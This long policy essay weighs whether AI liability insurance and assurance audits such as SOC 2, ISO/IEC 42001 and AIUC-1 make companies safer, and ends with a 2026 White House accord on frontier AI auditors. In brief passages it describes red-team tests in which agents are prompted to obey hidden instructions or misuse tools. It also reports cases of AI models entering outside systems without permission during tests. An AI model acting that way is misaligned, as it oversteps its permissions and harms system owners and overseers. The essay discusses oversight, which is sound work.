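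Trout and colleagues would have insurers require a detailed technical report before settling any major claim. To limit accumulation, they also recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by the underlying frontier model, including its false statements. Suppose the trucking company's agent again tells a customer that solvents can go in any dry room. To apply the exclusion, the insurer would have to find out whether the model made up the advice or the company's own instructions led to it. The insurer might rerun the customer's question on the model without the company's software, but it would need good logs, and few claims are large enough to justify the work. If the model had made up the advice, the company would have no cover for the kind of mistake it probably bought the policy for.

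## Does liability insurance make the insured more careful?

An insurer that demands tests and filters for the trucking company's AI agent also promises to pay for most of the agent's mistakes. The demands should make the company more careful, but the promise of payment could make it less careful, a problem called moral hazard, and cancel out the benefit. Kenneth Abraham's *Liability Insurance and Accident Prevention* describes the law as ambivalent about liability insurance for this reason, even though the insurance helps injured people get paid.

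### What counts as an improvement?

Insurance has a net regulatory effect if it reduces harm compared with liability alone, even after accounting for moral hazard. For example, the agent might cause $100,000 of harm a year if the trucking company had no insurance and paid every claim itself. Once insured, the company checks fewer quotes, and expected harm rises to $130,000. The insurer then requires a filter that lowers it to $115,000. The insurer can truthfully say the filter prevented $15,000 of harm, but expected harm is still $15,000 higher than it would be without insurance, so there is no net regulatory effect.

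Insurers' good work is fairly easy to document. It is much harder to find out what their customers would have done without insurance.

### The case for insurers as regulators

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers often have better information about risk than a government agency, and a stronger reason to assess it correctly. An insurer that underprices a dangerous factory has to pay the claims, whereas an inspector who overlooks the danger keeps her salary. Once the insurer has collected the premium, it gains from every accident its customer avoids. An insurer that finds a cheap safety measure can also require it, charge less than its competitors and win their customers.

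The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published a condensed version with examples. LoJack, a hidden transmitter that helps police find stolen cars, also protects cars that don't have one, because it deters thieves in general. Protecting strangers' cars doesn't benefit the driver who installs LoJack, but it does benefit an insurer that covers many of those cars, so insurers often took 20% off that driver's premium.

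Ben-Shahar and Logue also point out that an insurer can offer a choice where an agency would impose a rule. If a sprinkler system earns a discount, owners who can install one cheaply will do so and others will pay the higher premium. Baker and Swedloff (2013), in *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, sort liability insurers' tools into seven categories and likewise argue that these tools can work as a form of regulation.

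Some insurers can do more than others to prevent harm. A manufacturer's liability insurer examines its designs and quality controls, while a health insurer that pays for an injured customer's treatment usually doesn't know which products he uses. Ben-Shahar and Logue therefore see an advantage in strict liability for manufacturers, since it leaves the loss with the insurer that can help prevent it. By the same logic, the trucking company's insurer could do more to prevent harm from the agent than the health insurers of everyone along the route.

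But Ben-Shahar and Logue mainly compare insurers with agencies and courts. They show that insurers do much of a regulator's work, but that doesn't prove that insured companies cause less harm than uninsured ones would. They also concede that "the profit motive is not a panacea".

### The case against

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Cristian Trout collects the arguments on both sides and proposes a way to decide between them. Trout works for AIUC, which would gain if lawmakers relied more on insurance. He says that AIUC did not fund the research and that he finished it before joining.

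The main skeptics he discusses are Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, who also wrote the critique of AI insurance with Josephine Wolff. They think much of what is called regulation by insurers only limits a problem that insurance created. A deductible, for example, keeps a company careful only by leaving part of each loss uninsured.

Abraham and Schwarcz also doubt that competition leads insurers to invest in safety. If an insurer pays an engineer to make the trucking company's agent safer, a competitor that didn't pay for the engineer can offer the company a lower premium the next year. *The Dark Side of Insurance* (Avraham and Porat, 2023) goes further and argues that each insurer wants its own customers to have fewer accidents in the short term, but insurers as a group need risk to continue, because nobody buys insurance against a danger that has disappeared. Other scholars dispute this.

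The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Ben-Shahar and Logue claim only that insurers sometimes do better than government, and Trout says it is undisputed that insurance sometimes reduces harm. They disagree about how often this happens and under what conditions.

### When could insurance improve on liability?

Trout concedes to skeptics that liability alone would lead a company to take the right amount of care if it understood its risks, could pay any judgment and faced courts that worked well. Insurance can therefore reduce harm only if something has already distorted the company's incentives, so Trout first looks for such distortions.

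| Distortion | How insurance might help | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| The company could not pay for the worst accidents | The premium charges it every year for losses it would otherwise escape | It has little reason to buy the cover unless somebody requires it |
| Safety research is expensive and competitors can copy it | An insurer that covers several competitors gains from all the accidents the research prevents | Competing insurers can copy each other too |
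| One company's accident damages the whole industry's reputation | An insurer can hold every company to a minimum standard | It has to cover most of the industry |
| The company fears bankruptcy from low profits more than it fears an accident | An insurer can refuse cover to a company that cuts safety too far | This sets a floor but may not produce the best level of care |
| The company expects the government to help after a disaster | Private insurance pays part of the cost first | Governments cannot credibly promise not to help |
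| Managers underrate rare disasters, or expect to have left before one happens | The premium turns a distant loss into a yearly cost | Underwriters can be shortsighted too |

These distortions matter less when the victims are customers, who can switch to a competitor if they see the danger. Trout therefore expects insurance to help most with rare, very large accidents that hurt third parties.

Trout then asks whether insurers would use the opportunity, which depends partly on the customer. An inspection costs about the same for a small policy as for a large one, so insurers put more work into big corporate clients. Industry insiders told him that policies with limits above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of attention.

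The effect also depends on the kind of risk. A liability insurer can reduce its losses by preventing accidents or by winning lawsuits, and when the law is vague, winning lawsuits may be cheaper. Trout prefers strict liability partly because it leaves less to argue about. Insurers also struggle with harm that takes decades to appear. Companies exposed workers to asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s, but the big lawsuits came much later, when higher premiums could no longer change what the companies had done. With an unfamiliar risk, insurers prefer to sell small policies and use the claims to work out what to charge, but waiting for claims is too risky when a single one could be enormous.

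Specialist insurers tend to prevent more losses than general ones, and Trout finds that mutuals, which their policyholders own, have the best record. An insurer with little competition can also keep more of the benefit of its safety work. But under a negligence rule, it may have a reason to keep standards low. Courts often judge reasonable care by normal industry practice, so an insurer that covers every developer might pay less in claims if none of them adopted an expensive safeguard.

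### What does this imply for frontier developers?

Trout's earlier papers treated the inability to pay as the main distortion among AI developers, but he now concludes, to his surprise, that it is not. He estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay that much themselves, though startups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. These are 2025 figures, and he warns that the startups' finances are volatile. Even the four large companies might be unable to pay for a disaster that cost trillions, but insurance would not correct that distortion, because the cover would run out long before the company's own money did.

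Trout puts more weight on the race between developers. He argues that they neglect catastrophic risk, citing reports that some rushed their tests for dangerous abilities or ran them only after release. He also notes that OpenAI disbanded the team that worked on controlling future superhuman AI. In a survey of machine learning researchers, 70% wanted safety research to have higher priority. This is reasonable evidence that developers do less about safety than many experts want, but it doesn't show that an insurer would make them more careful.

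Trout also suspects founders of overconfidence, which is consistent with the warnings he quotes from them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilization at 10–25%. Trout defines an optimist as somebody who estimates the average risk correctly and believes that his own is lower. A founder could therefore sincerely fear AI and still think that his company is the safest one to build it.

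Trout's conditions for effective insurance are only partly met. There are few developers, and they are large enough to justify an insurer's full attention, but most of the other conditions are missing. The technology changes quickly, the law is unsettled, and insurers exclude most catastrophes. The richest developers can also insure themselves through a captive, an insurer they own, which is unlikely to make demands of its owner. Trout concludes that insurance could make developers much safer but won't do so unless governments intervene.

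Trout sees much less room for improvement in small, frequent accidents that hurt customers, the kind that most AI insurance policies now on sale cover. A developer whose chatbot invents refund rules will lose business whether or not the developer is insured. He thinks it is too early to tell whether these insurance policies make anyone more careful, although his own employer helps sell them.

### Did older kinds of insurance reduce harm?

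In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) supports his case with examples from fire, electricity, factories and cars. His 2025 article includes a less encouraging example, directors' and officers' insurance.

| Insurance | What insurers did | What happened | Did insurers cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | Encouraged brick buildings and better firefighting equipment in 18th-century Philadelphia | Trout gives no figure for fire losses | Perhaps, but people in a crowded wooden city had their own reasons to build in brick |
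| Electrical goods | Paid for safety standards and certification | No figure for accidents | Insurers helped create the standards, but their effect on safety is unclear |
| Workers' compensation | Sent inspectors and safety engineers to workplaces | Injury rates fell by 50% between 1926 and 1945 | Probably in part, alongside new liability law and better technology |
| Cars | Funded crash ratings and lobbied for mandatory airbags | Deaths per mile fell by 90% over the 20th century | Probably in part, but this work began only after the Second World War |
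| Directors' and officers' | Often did little to limit misconduct | Researchers studied what insurers did, not how much misconduct occurred | There was no improvement to explain |

The logic is clearest in the fire example. A fireproof house also protects the houses next to it, so an insurer that covers the whole street benefits from the protection of all of them. But measuring how much insurers achieved would require comparing Philadelphia with a similar city that had few insurers.

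The 50% figure for workers' compensation is hard to interpret. In the 1910s, new laws made employers pay for workplace injuries regardless of fault. Insurers' engineers began their work under the same laws, so we can't tell how much of the later fall in injuries was due to them and how much to the new liability. Ben-Shahar and Logue cite more direct evidence that experience rating, in which an employer's premium rises with its own past claims, improved safety, especially at larger firms. But an employer without insurance would have paid for every injury in full, so experience rating restores only some of the incentive that insurance removed. The evidence therefore shows that well-priced insurance improves safety more than badly priced insurance does, but not that either improves it more than having no insurance.

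Studies of car insurance are better, but they disagree. Trout cites Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004), who examined traffic deaths and found strong evidence that car insurance creates moral hazard. Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman (2021) studied drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. Safer drivers were more likely to sign up, but those who did also became about 30% safer. This is good evidence that monitoring changes behavior. The study compares two groups of insured drivers, though, so the moral hazard that Cohen and Dehejia found could still outweigh the benefit.

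Directors' and officers' insurance is an awkward case for Trout. Its customers are companies, which insurers usually watch more closely than consumers, and it covers the kind of people who approve an AI model's release. Yet Tom Baker and Sean Griffith (2006) found that the insurers often failed to take steps that could meaningfully limit corporate misconduct. Trout cites a similar finding by Shauhin Talesh (2015), that insurers covering employment claims concentrated on teaching employers to avoid lawsuits rather than to run a fair workplace.

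Trout's best evidence comes from pollution insurance. The studies he cites suggest that insurance reduced catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks. For small, frequent pollution, insurance helped only weakly at best and sometimes made things worse. This matches his prediction about rare, large accidents. However, he doesn't explain what each study compared insurance with. Private insurance that works better than a government fund might still work worse than liability alone.

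### Cyber insurance as the closest test

Schwarcz and Wolff think cyber insurance is the best guide to AI insurance. Both cover fast-changing software whose failures companies often keep secret. When insurers began selling cyber insurance, state laws required companies to report breaches of personal data but few other attacks. Insurers had little data on those other attacks, so they mostly covered data breaches.

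As cyber insurers expanded to cover other attacks, they had to judge each customer's defenses, and they relied on long questionnaires that often missed important details. A company could truthfully report that it used multi-factor authentication, a second login step, even if it had set this up badly. Because insurers couldn't measure security well, they based most premiums on a customer's revenue or industry. Two retailers with the same sales might pay the same premium although one had spent far more on security, and the losses that spending prevented would mainly have been the insurer's.

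Then criminals changed their methods. Schwarcz and Wolff describe a huge, unexpected rise in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, after which insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

Trout (2025) gives a more favorable account based on loss ratios, the claims an insurer pays divided by the premiums it collects. He says insurers normally aim for 40–60%. In 2017 the NotPetya attack alone cost insurers about $3 billion, but the cyber insurance industry's loss ratio for the year was only 32.4%. Between 2015 and 2017, about one in twenty insurers writing the most complex policies paid out more than they collected. Loss ratios rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which Trout attributes to the COVID-19 pandemic, and later returned to their earlier level.

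The pandemic can't explain ransomware claims from 2019, though it may have made a growing problem worse. Trout also says a loss ratio below 40% may be a sign that insurers are charging too much, so the 2017 figure suggests cautious rather than accurate pricing. He acknowledges that insurers also protected their profits with exclusions and low limits.

More importantly, an insurer's loss ratio can fall without its customers becoming any safer. An insurer that collects $100 million in premiums and pays $60 million in claims has a loss ratio of 60%. If it doubles its premiums and keeps the same customers, who suffer the same attacks, the ratio falls to 30%. Trout's figures show that insurers learned to make money from cyber risk, but they don't show that customers became harder to attack.

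Insurers have since changed their methods. According to Trout's 2026 article, they now agree on requiring certain controls, including multi-factor authentication and software that watches each computer for signs of an attack. They also scan customers' systems continuously, with help from specialist startups and cloud companies. A scan might find within days an exposed server that a yearly questionnaire could miss for months. But Schwarcz and Wolff reported in October 2025 that many insurers still relied on questionnaires for fear of upsetting customers.

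### How does Trout answer the skeptics?

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to lack data for the same reason cyber insurers did, since companies don't have to report most AI incidents. They add that a victim may never learn that AI was involved, for example if a criminal used it to write malicious software. Trout calls the lack of data "distracting and misleading", because every new risk starts without any. He argues that insurers can test an AI system cheaply and already know what a copyright lawsuit costs. This is a fair answer only if test results predict losses, which nobody has yet shown for AI agents.

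Schwarcz and Wolff argue that a premium based on revenue gives a company no reason to add safeguards. Trout accepts that insurers may fail to price individual AI systems accurately, but replies that even a crude premium can discourage a company from using AI too widely, because the premium rises as the company does more. This depends on how the insurer calculates the premium. If it charges the trucking company for each booking the agent handles, the company has a reason to give the agent less work, but if it charges by total revenue, the company pays the same whether the agent handles 1,000 bookings or 200,000.

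Schwarcz and Wolff also disagree with Trout about whether insurers know which safeguards to demand. They observe that cyber insurers lack good evidence about which controls work best, partly because the lawyers who run investigations keep the details out of the record. Trout takes insurers' agreement on multi-factor authentication as proof that they can find lasting solutions, but insurers can agree on a control without measuring its effect. Lasting controls may also be harder to find for AI agents, which do more kinds of work with each new model and can fail without being attacked.

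Schwarcz and Wolff disagree with Trout about catastrophes partly because they are describing different situations, so both views could be right. Schwarcz and Wolff describe what insurers do when left alone. They expect accumulation risk to make insurers wary of selling large policies, and companies may then ignore the largest dangers. Trout expects the same by default, but he argues that an insurer with billions of dollars at stake would have to study the danger closely and insist on strong safeguards, and he cites nuclear power as an example.

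Schwarcz and Wolff have the stronger argument about the insurance that exists today. Trout has shown how a different kind of insurance might work, and the pollution studies give him some support.

### What evidence would settle it?

Both sides support laws that make AI companies disclose their risks and safeguards, and both see SB 53 as progress. They agree that insurers sometimes protect a customer from lawsuits without making that customer safer, and that insurance won't work well as regulation without government help. According to Trout, even the skeptics accept that specialist insurers can reduce losses. But Trout wants AI developers to pay for certain catastrophes regardless of fault, whereas Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that stricter liability would make many AI systems safer.

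Researchers could test these views by looking at what happens after an insurer introduces a new requirement. If Trout is right, customers should cause less harm. If Schwarcz and Wolff are right, the insurer may pay less in claims while the harm stays about the same.

Researchers could run this test using renewal dates, which probably have little to do with how careful a company is. Suppose an insurer announces in January that customers must test their AI agents before every update, and applies the rule as each policy comes up for renewal. Companies that renew in January would have to comply 11 months before those that renew in December. Researchers could compare how many serious mistakes the two groups' agents make per 1,000 tasks during those months, including mistakes that never lead to a claim.

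This would measure the effect of the requirement but not the moral hazard, which could affect both groups. To measure moral hazard, researchers would also need similar companies without AI cover. They couldn't simply compare buyers with non-buyers, because careful companies may be more likely to buy insurance. The new AI exclusions might help. If an insurer adds one to every customer's policy, careful and careless companies both lose their cover, and researchers could see whether their agents then cause more or less harm.

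Insurers' records aren't enough for either comparison, because a company without insurance files no claims. Researchers would need incident reports that companies must file whether or not they are insured.

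## What does an AI assurance report check?

An auditor can examine a company's AI before anything goes wrong, whether or not the company has insurance. The trucking company's big customer was counting on this when it asked for an outside audit. But if the customer had asked only for "an AI audit", the company could have sent any of four kinds of document, two of which don't involve testing the AI agent.

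### Four documents with similar names

The best-known assurance report is the SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report, in which a certified public accountant (CPA) gives an opinion on how a company protects its customers' data. The accountants' professional body, the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), writes the criteria, which cover security, availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity (whether a system handles data completely and accurately). A report may cover all five or only one. A Type 1 report describes the controls on a single date. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether they worked over several months.

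Amy Pawlicki, an AICPA vice president, explains in Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* that a SOC 2 report gives the same level of assurance as an audit of a company's accounts. That level describes how sure accountants have to be, not how much they examine. An accountant could be very sure that only authorized staff can open the trucking company's booking records without knowing what its agent tells customers about solvents.

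ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organization manages AI. To get a certificate, a company shows an outside auditor its policies, its risk assessments and who is responsible for what. National accreditation bodies approve the firms that issue the certificates. The American body, ANAB, first approved a firm for this standard in September 2024, according to Sensiba, an accounting firm that audits against both ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1. Sensiba points out that the ISO standard does not measure whether a particular agent's safeguards work. The trucking company could probably earn the certificate by showing that it had assessed the risk of bad routes and put a manager in charge of it, even if the agent kept choosing bad routes.

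AIUC-1, the standard behind AIUC's insurance, applies to a specific AI agent. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, cybersecurity executive Zeltser counts more than 50 controls in six areas: security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society.

A technical evaluation can be done without reviewing the company's management. The client and the tester agree on what to test, such as whether DLA Piper's lawyers can provoke unlawful answers from a chatbot.

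| | SOC 2 report | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | AIUC-1 certificate | Technical evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | AICPA's, for up to five subjects | International standard for managing AI | AIUC's, for AI agents | Whatever client and tester agree |
| Evidence | Records and tests of controls over data | Policies, risk assessments, interviews | Policies, code, logs and attacks on the agent | The system's answers and actions |
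| Period | One date, or several months | Normally three years, with a shorter audit each year | One year, with new tests every quarter | The version tested, at that time |
| Who approves the assessor | State boards license CPAs, and other CPAs review their work | National accreditation bodies | AIUC | Usually nobody |
| What a pass does not mean | That the AI gives safe answers | That any particular AI system works | That the company's other agents are safe | That the next version will behave the same way |

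The client has a lot of say in what the auditor examines. In Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, Danielle Supkis Cheek of Caseware, which sells auditing software, calls this "scope negotiation". The vendor first decides which AI risks it wants to control, and that decision helps determine the criteria. The AICPA's Carrie Kostelec expects audits of developers to look more at how the AI functions and audits of deployers to look more at governance. This could leave a gap at the trucking company, where many of the agent's mistakes may come from the company's own instructions and the systems it connects the agent to.

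### An AIUC-1 audit, step by step

Suppose the trucking company decides to have its agent certified. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes the process from the point of view of the first audit firm that AIUC approved, which earns fees from these audits. It goes roughly like this:

1. The company chooses which agent to certify. Schellman suggests starting with the one that could do the most damage. Zeltser notes that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the company might include the software that takes bookings and leave out the software that reroutes trucks.
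2. AIUC's staff compare the company's policies, technical documents and safeguards with the standard. They might find that the agent has no rule for passing a question about chemicals to a person.
3. The company fixes the gaps with AIUC's help.
4. AIUC attacks the agent. It tries to make the agent state falsehoods, leak data, obey instructions hidden in a message or use its tools unsafely.
5. An audit firm such as Schellman examines the evidence and decides whether the company meets the standard. According to Sensiba, this includes code, settings and logs from the system that customers actually use.
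6. AIUC issues the certificate.

Schellman estimates that the process takes four to eight weeks for most organizations. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* gives five to ten weeks for companies that already have AI governance in place. Afterwards, AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter, and the audit firm returns after a year. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

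Schellman, the audit firm, mainly reviews documents and records. It says it acts only as an independent assessor and gives no advice. AIUC runs the tests that show how the agent behaves, and also helps the company prepare for them. AIUC may still judge the results fairly, but less of the process is independent than "independent audit" suggests.

Published results don't help much. KPMG (2026) announced that one of its own agents had earned the certificate after more than 900 technical tests, but did not say how many the agent failed, either at first or after changes. The agent, aIQ Capture, interviews KPMG's staff by voice to collect their expertise, so its mistakes are unlikely to hurt people outside the firm. A KPMG executive fairly described the certificate to CFO Dive as "evidence of rigor" that does not eliminate risk.

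### One company writes the standard and sells the insurance

AIUC writes its own standard, approves the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance to the companies that pass. It is unusual for one organization to do all of this. The AICPA writes the SOC 2 criteria but does not insure the companies that meet them, and independent accreditation bodies approve the firms that certify against ISO/IEC 42001. AIUC gave the audit firm Sensiba provisional approval while it completed a trial audit, and Sensiba (2026) announced full approval in November.

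Zeltser compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated their debt and the agencies inflated the ratings. AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because a bad agent with a certificate would cost them money, which is a better answer than most auditors can give.

The strength of this answer depends on how much of each claim AIUC would pay itself. Suppose AIUC would earn $30,000 from certifying a doubtful agent that has a 1% chance of causing a $5 million claim. The expected claim is $50,000, so AIUC should refuse if it would pay the whole claim. If partner insurers would pay 90%, AIUC's expected loss is only $5,000, and it gains by issuing the certificate unless its partners object or its reputation suffers. The insurance also gives AIUC no direct reason to be strict with a company that wants the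 certificate but buys no cover, or to worry about harm above the policy limit.

In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint "assurance certification" for AI systems and agents. The two organizations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from such systems (Bramwell 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It is still a pilot, and the Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA's magazine, expects a full launch in early 2027. The magazine's November podcast refers to "SOC 2 plus AIUC-1", so the certification apparently combines an accountant's report on a company's controls with AIUC's standard for agents.

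The AICPA could supply some of the outside authority that AIUC lacks, because CPAs need a license, must follow independence rules and can face discipline from a state board. But AIUC would still be selling insurance to companies that pass its own standard. *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that the AICPA is also revising the SOC 2 criteria, with comments open until January 15, 2027. Both halves of the product may therefore change soon after it launches.

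### What the Big Four sell

Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, the Big Four accounting firms, all advertise some form of AI assurance. PwC launched Assurance for AI in June 2025 and called it the first of its kind (PwC, 2025). Its marketing page, *Building trust in your AI systems*, suggests that companies ask whether they have dealt with bias, model drift (a model becoming less accurate over time), security and risks from suppliers.

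KPMG offers formal assurance over AI systems against several existing frameworks. CPA Practice Advisor's *KPMG Boosts AI Trust Services with New AI Assurance Offerings* lists SOC, the US government's rules for cloud services, the SWIFT network for bank messages and the HITRUST framework (common in health care), among others. These four were written for data and system security, not for the behavior of AI agents.

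EY has been adapting SOC reports to AI and developing services that cover a system from development to retirement. Richard Jackson, who leads its work on AI in assurance, told the Journal of Accountancy that auditors have to supplement general frameworks because an AI that books vacations and one that performs heart surgery need very different levels of precision.

PwC's and KPMG's lists include neither catastrophic misuse nor loss of control over a model. An auditor who tailors the work to the client, as Jackson recommends, could add them, but the client would have to ask and someone would have to write the criteria. The market is also young. CPA Canada's *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI* (2025), a press release promoting accountants for this work, quotes one of the organization's experts as saying that many firms are "still exploring" it.

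AIUC-1 comes closest to covering catastrophe. CompliancePoint lists two controls under "society", which require a company to "implement or document" guardrails against AI-enabled cyberattacks and against catastrophic misuse. Zeltser warns that paperwork alone can satisfy some of these requirements, so the trucking company might be able to pass by citing the safeguards that the frontier developer says it built into the model, without anyone testing whether they work. AIUC does test whether a company's agent uses its tools without permission, which is a small-scale version of losing control, but this would not reveal whether the underlying model could escape its developer.

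### Reports that all look the same

A standard offers no protection if the auditor doesn't do the work. In early 2026 the AICPA warned about technology vendors that promise quick, cheap SOC 2 reports, sometimes within hours. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* describes how they operate. A vendor sells software that connects to a client's systems and collects evidence automatically, which saves everybody time. Most vendors can't legally sign the report, so they send the client to a CPA firm, often a small one. Some advertise thousands of reports a year.

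Problems can arise when a CPA firm depends on one software vendor for clients. The firm may hesitate to ask for more time or report a weakness, and it may also accept a client's answers without checking them. An auditor who asks whether former employees lose access to the booking system can write down "yes", or she can compare the login records with a list of everyone who left that year, and the report can contain the same sentence either way.

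Terry O'Brien, who serves on the AICPA's SOC 2 working group, told the magazine that any five of a template firm's reports would be identical except for the client's logo. In the podcast, Pawlicki described vendors that allegedly promise clean opinions and write boilerplate reports, which a CPA then signs without examining anything. She did not name a vendor and agreed that most SOC reports are done properly.

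These warnings come from interested parties. The AICPA's members lose business to cheap reports, and O'Brien works for Schellman, which sells more expensive ones. But they also have a reason not to exaggerate, because they are criticizing their own profession's best-known product. They don't say how many reports are bad or give evidence on whether companies with templated reports suffer more data breaches. A researcher could find out by repeating some of the tests in a random sample of SOC 2 reports, but companies share these reports only with customers and others who know their systems.

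### New York City's compulsory audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to get an independent bias audit every year and publish the results. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the women's impact ratio is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city's law sets no minimum ratio.

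Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students look for these audits on the websites of 391 employers. The students found audits for 18 employers, or about 5%. Only 13 employers had posted the notice that tells applicants about the tool. Wright and colleagues did not conclude that most employers were breaking the law, because the law lets employers judge whether it applies to them. The students could not tell whether an employer with no posted audit didn't use such a tool, thought a human had enough say in the decision to exempt it, or was breaking the law.

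Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with an unfavorable result could also decide that the law didn't cover its tool and leave the audit unpublished. The published audits may therefore be a poor guide to the unpublished ones.

The New York State Comptroller later audited how the responsible city agency had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide on a compliance website, reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential breaches that the city had missed, while the city had found one. The two groups of officials applied the same law and reached very different results. The count doesn't show that half of the companies broke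 the law, because one company could account for several potential breaches and nobody had established that any of the 17 was a violation.

The Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", partly because of inaccurate reviews and poor handling of complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). A summary of the Comptroller's audit on the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) adds that the agency had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. The Comptroller's staff probably had some of the same trouble. Neither they nor Wright and colleagues measured whether the employers' audits made hiring fairer.

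### Is a narrow audit better than none?

Defenders of assurance can accept most of these criticisms and still think a limited audit is worth having. It makes a company write down which AI systems it uses and who is responsible for them. AIUC-1 also calls for logs of what an agent did and said, so that somebody can investigate incidents. If the trucking company's agent sent solvents past a school for a month, the logs would show when this started and which bookings were affected, details that the company, its insurer and a court might otherwise have to guess.

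An audit can also lead to improvements before anyone sees the report, as it did with the property agent built by ElevenLabs' customer. Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's SOC 2 working group, argues that security-conscious companies treat an auditor's findings as a chance to improve their controls. If enough buyers insist on a certificate, careless vendors also have to improve or lose sales. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a nonprofit that keeps a public registry of cloud providers' security, now lets providers display AIUC-1 certification there, which makes it easier for buyers to insist on it.

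New York's experience shows that an audit can't raise the minimum for employers who decide they don't need to be audited. Templated reports can also fail to raise it, because a vendor can buy the report without making the improvements. Audits can also do harm that no report records. A customer who sees a certificate may stop asking questions, and the trucking company's managers may spend the year's safety budget on passing the audit rather than on a dispatcher to check chemical loads. Judges could make this worse by accepting certificates as proof of reasonable care, as they did with employers' anti-discrimination procedures.

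A narrow audit is probably worth having if the auditor tests the controls and the buyer checks what the report covers. The case is strongest for ordinary failures such as leaked data and false quotes, because testers can provoke these safely and count them. AIUC could supply much of the missing evidence from the tests it already runs. If it repeated the same tests and published how often agents failed each round, including the first, outsiders could see whether certified agents become safer.

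## Can outside auditors judge a frontier AI company?

The reports and certificates on sale in 2026 mostly cover companies that use AI or build products on somebody else's model. Several companies that train the most capable models have now agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors too, but the agreement is vague about what those auditors would do.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. In December the White House listed SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, in place of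 xAI.

The document is two pages long, including a page of signatures. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out its four commitments:

1. Each company will have internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and use. The controls should cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and stop models from hacking or entering other systems "in unintended ways".
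2. An internal team will check that the controls operate as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" will assess whether the controls operate as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board will receive reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and make sure the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards, and accepted that it might make sense to turn the commitments into law later. The wording about hacking follows a series of accidents. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models entered outside systems without permission during tests, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own.

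The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) lists the new deadlines. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says each company will also "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then. A company may hire its auditor a month before it settles the standards that the auditor is supposed to test. Neither report names an auditor that any of the six companies has chosen.

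There is no penalty for breaking the accord. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism. The Federal Trade Commission could in principle treat a broken promise as deception, but Trump left the commission out when he listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors. The promises are also so loose that a company would find it quite hard to break one.

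### What the accord leaves open

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, says the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her audit firm would gain from rules that favored accredited firms, but she is right about the text. A developer could keep the promise either by giving a team of specialists six months inside the company or by paying a consultant for a week of interviews.

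The phrase "operating as intended" is a bigger problem, because each company decides what it intends. Suppose a developer designs a filter to catch 60% of requests for help with nerve agents. An auditor who finds that it does can honestly report that the control operates as intended, although four in ten requests get through. The accord doesn't require her to judge whether 60% is enough, and the minimum standards due in January are the company's own.

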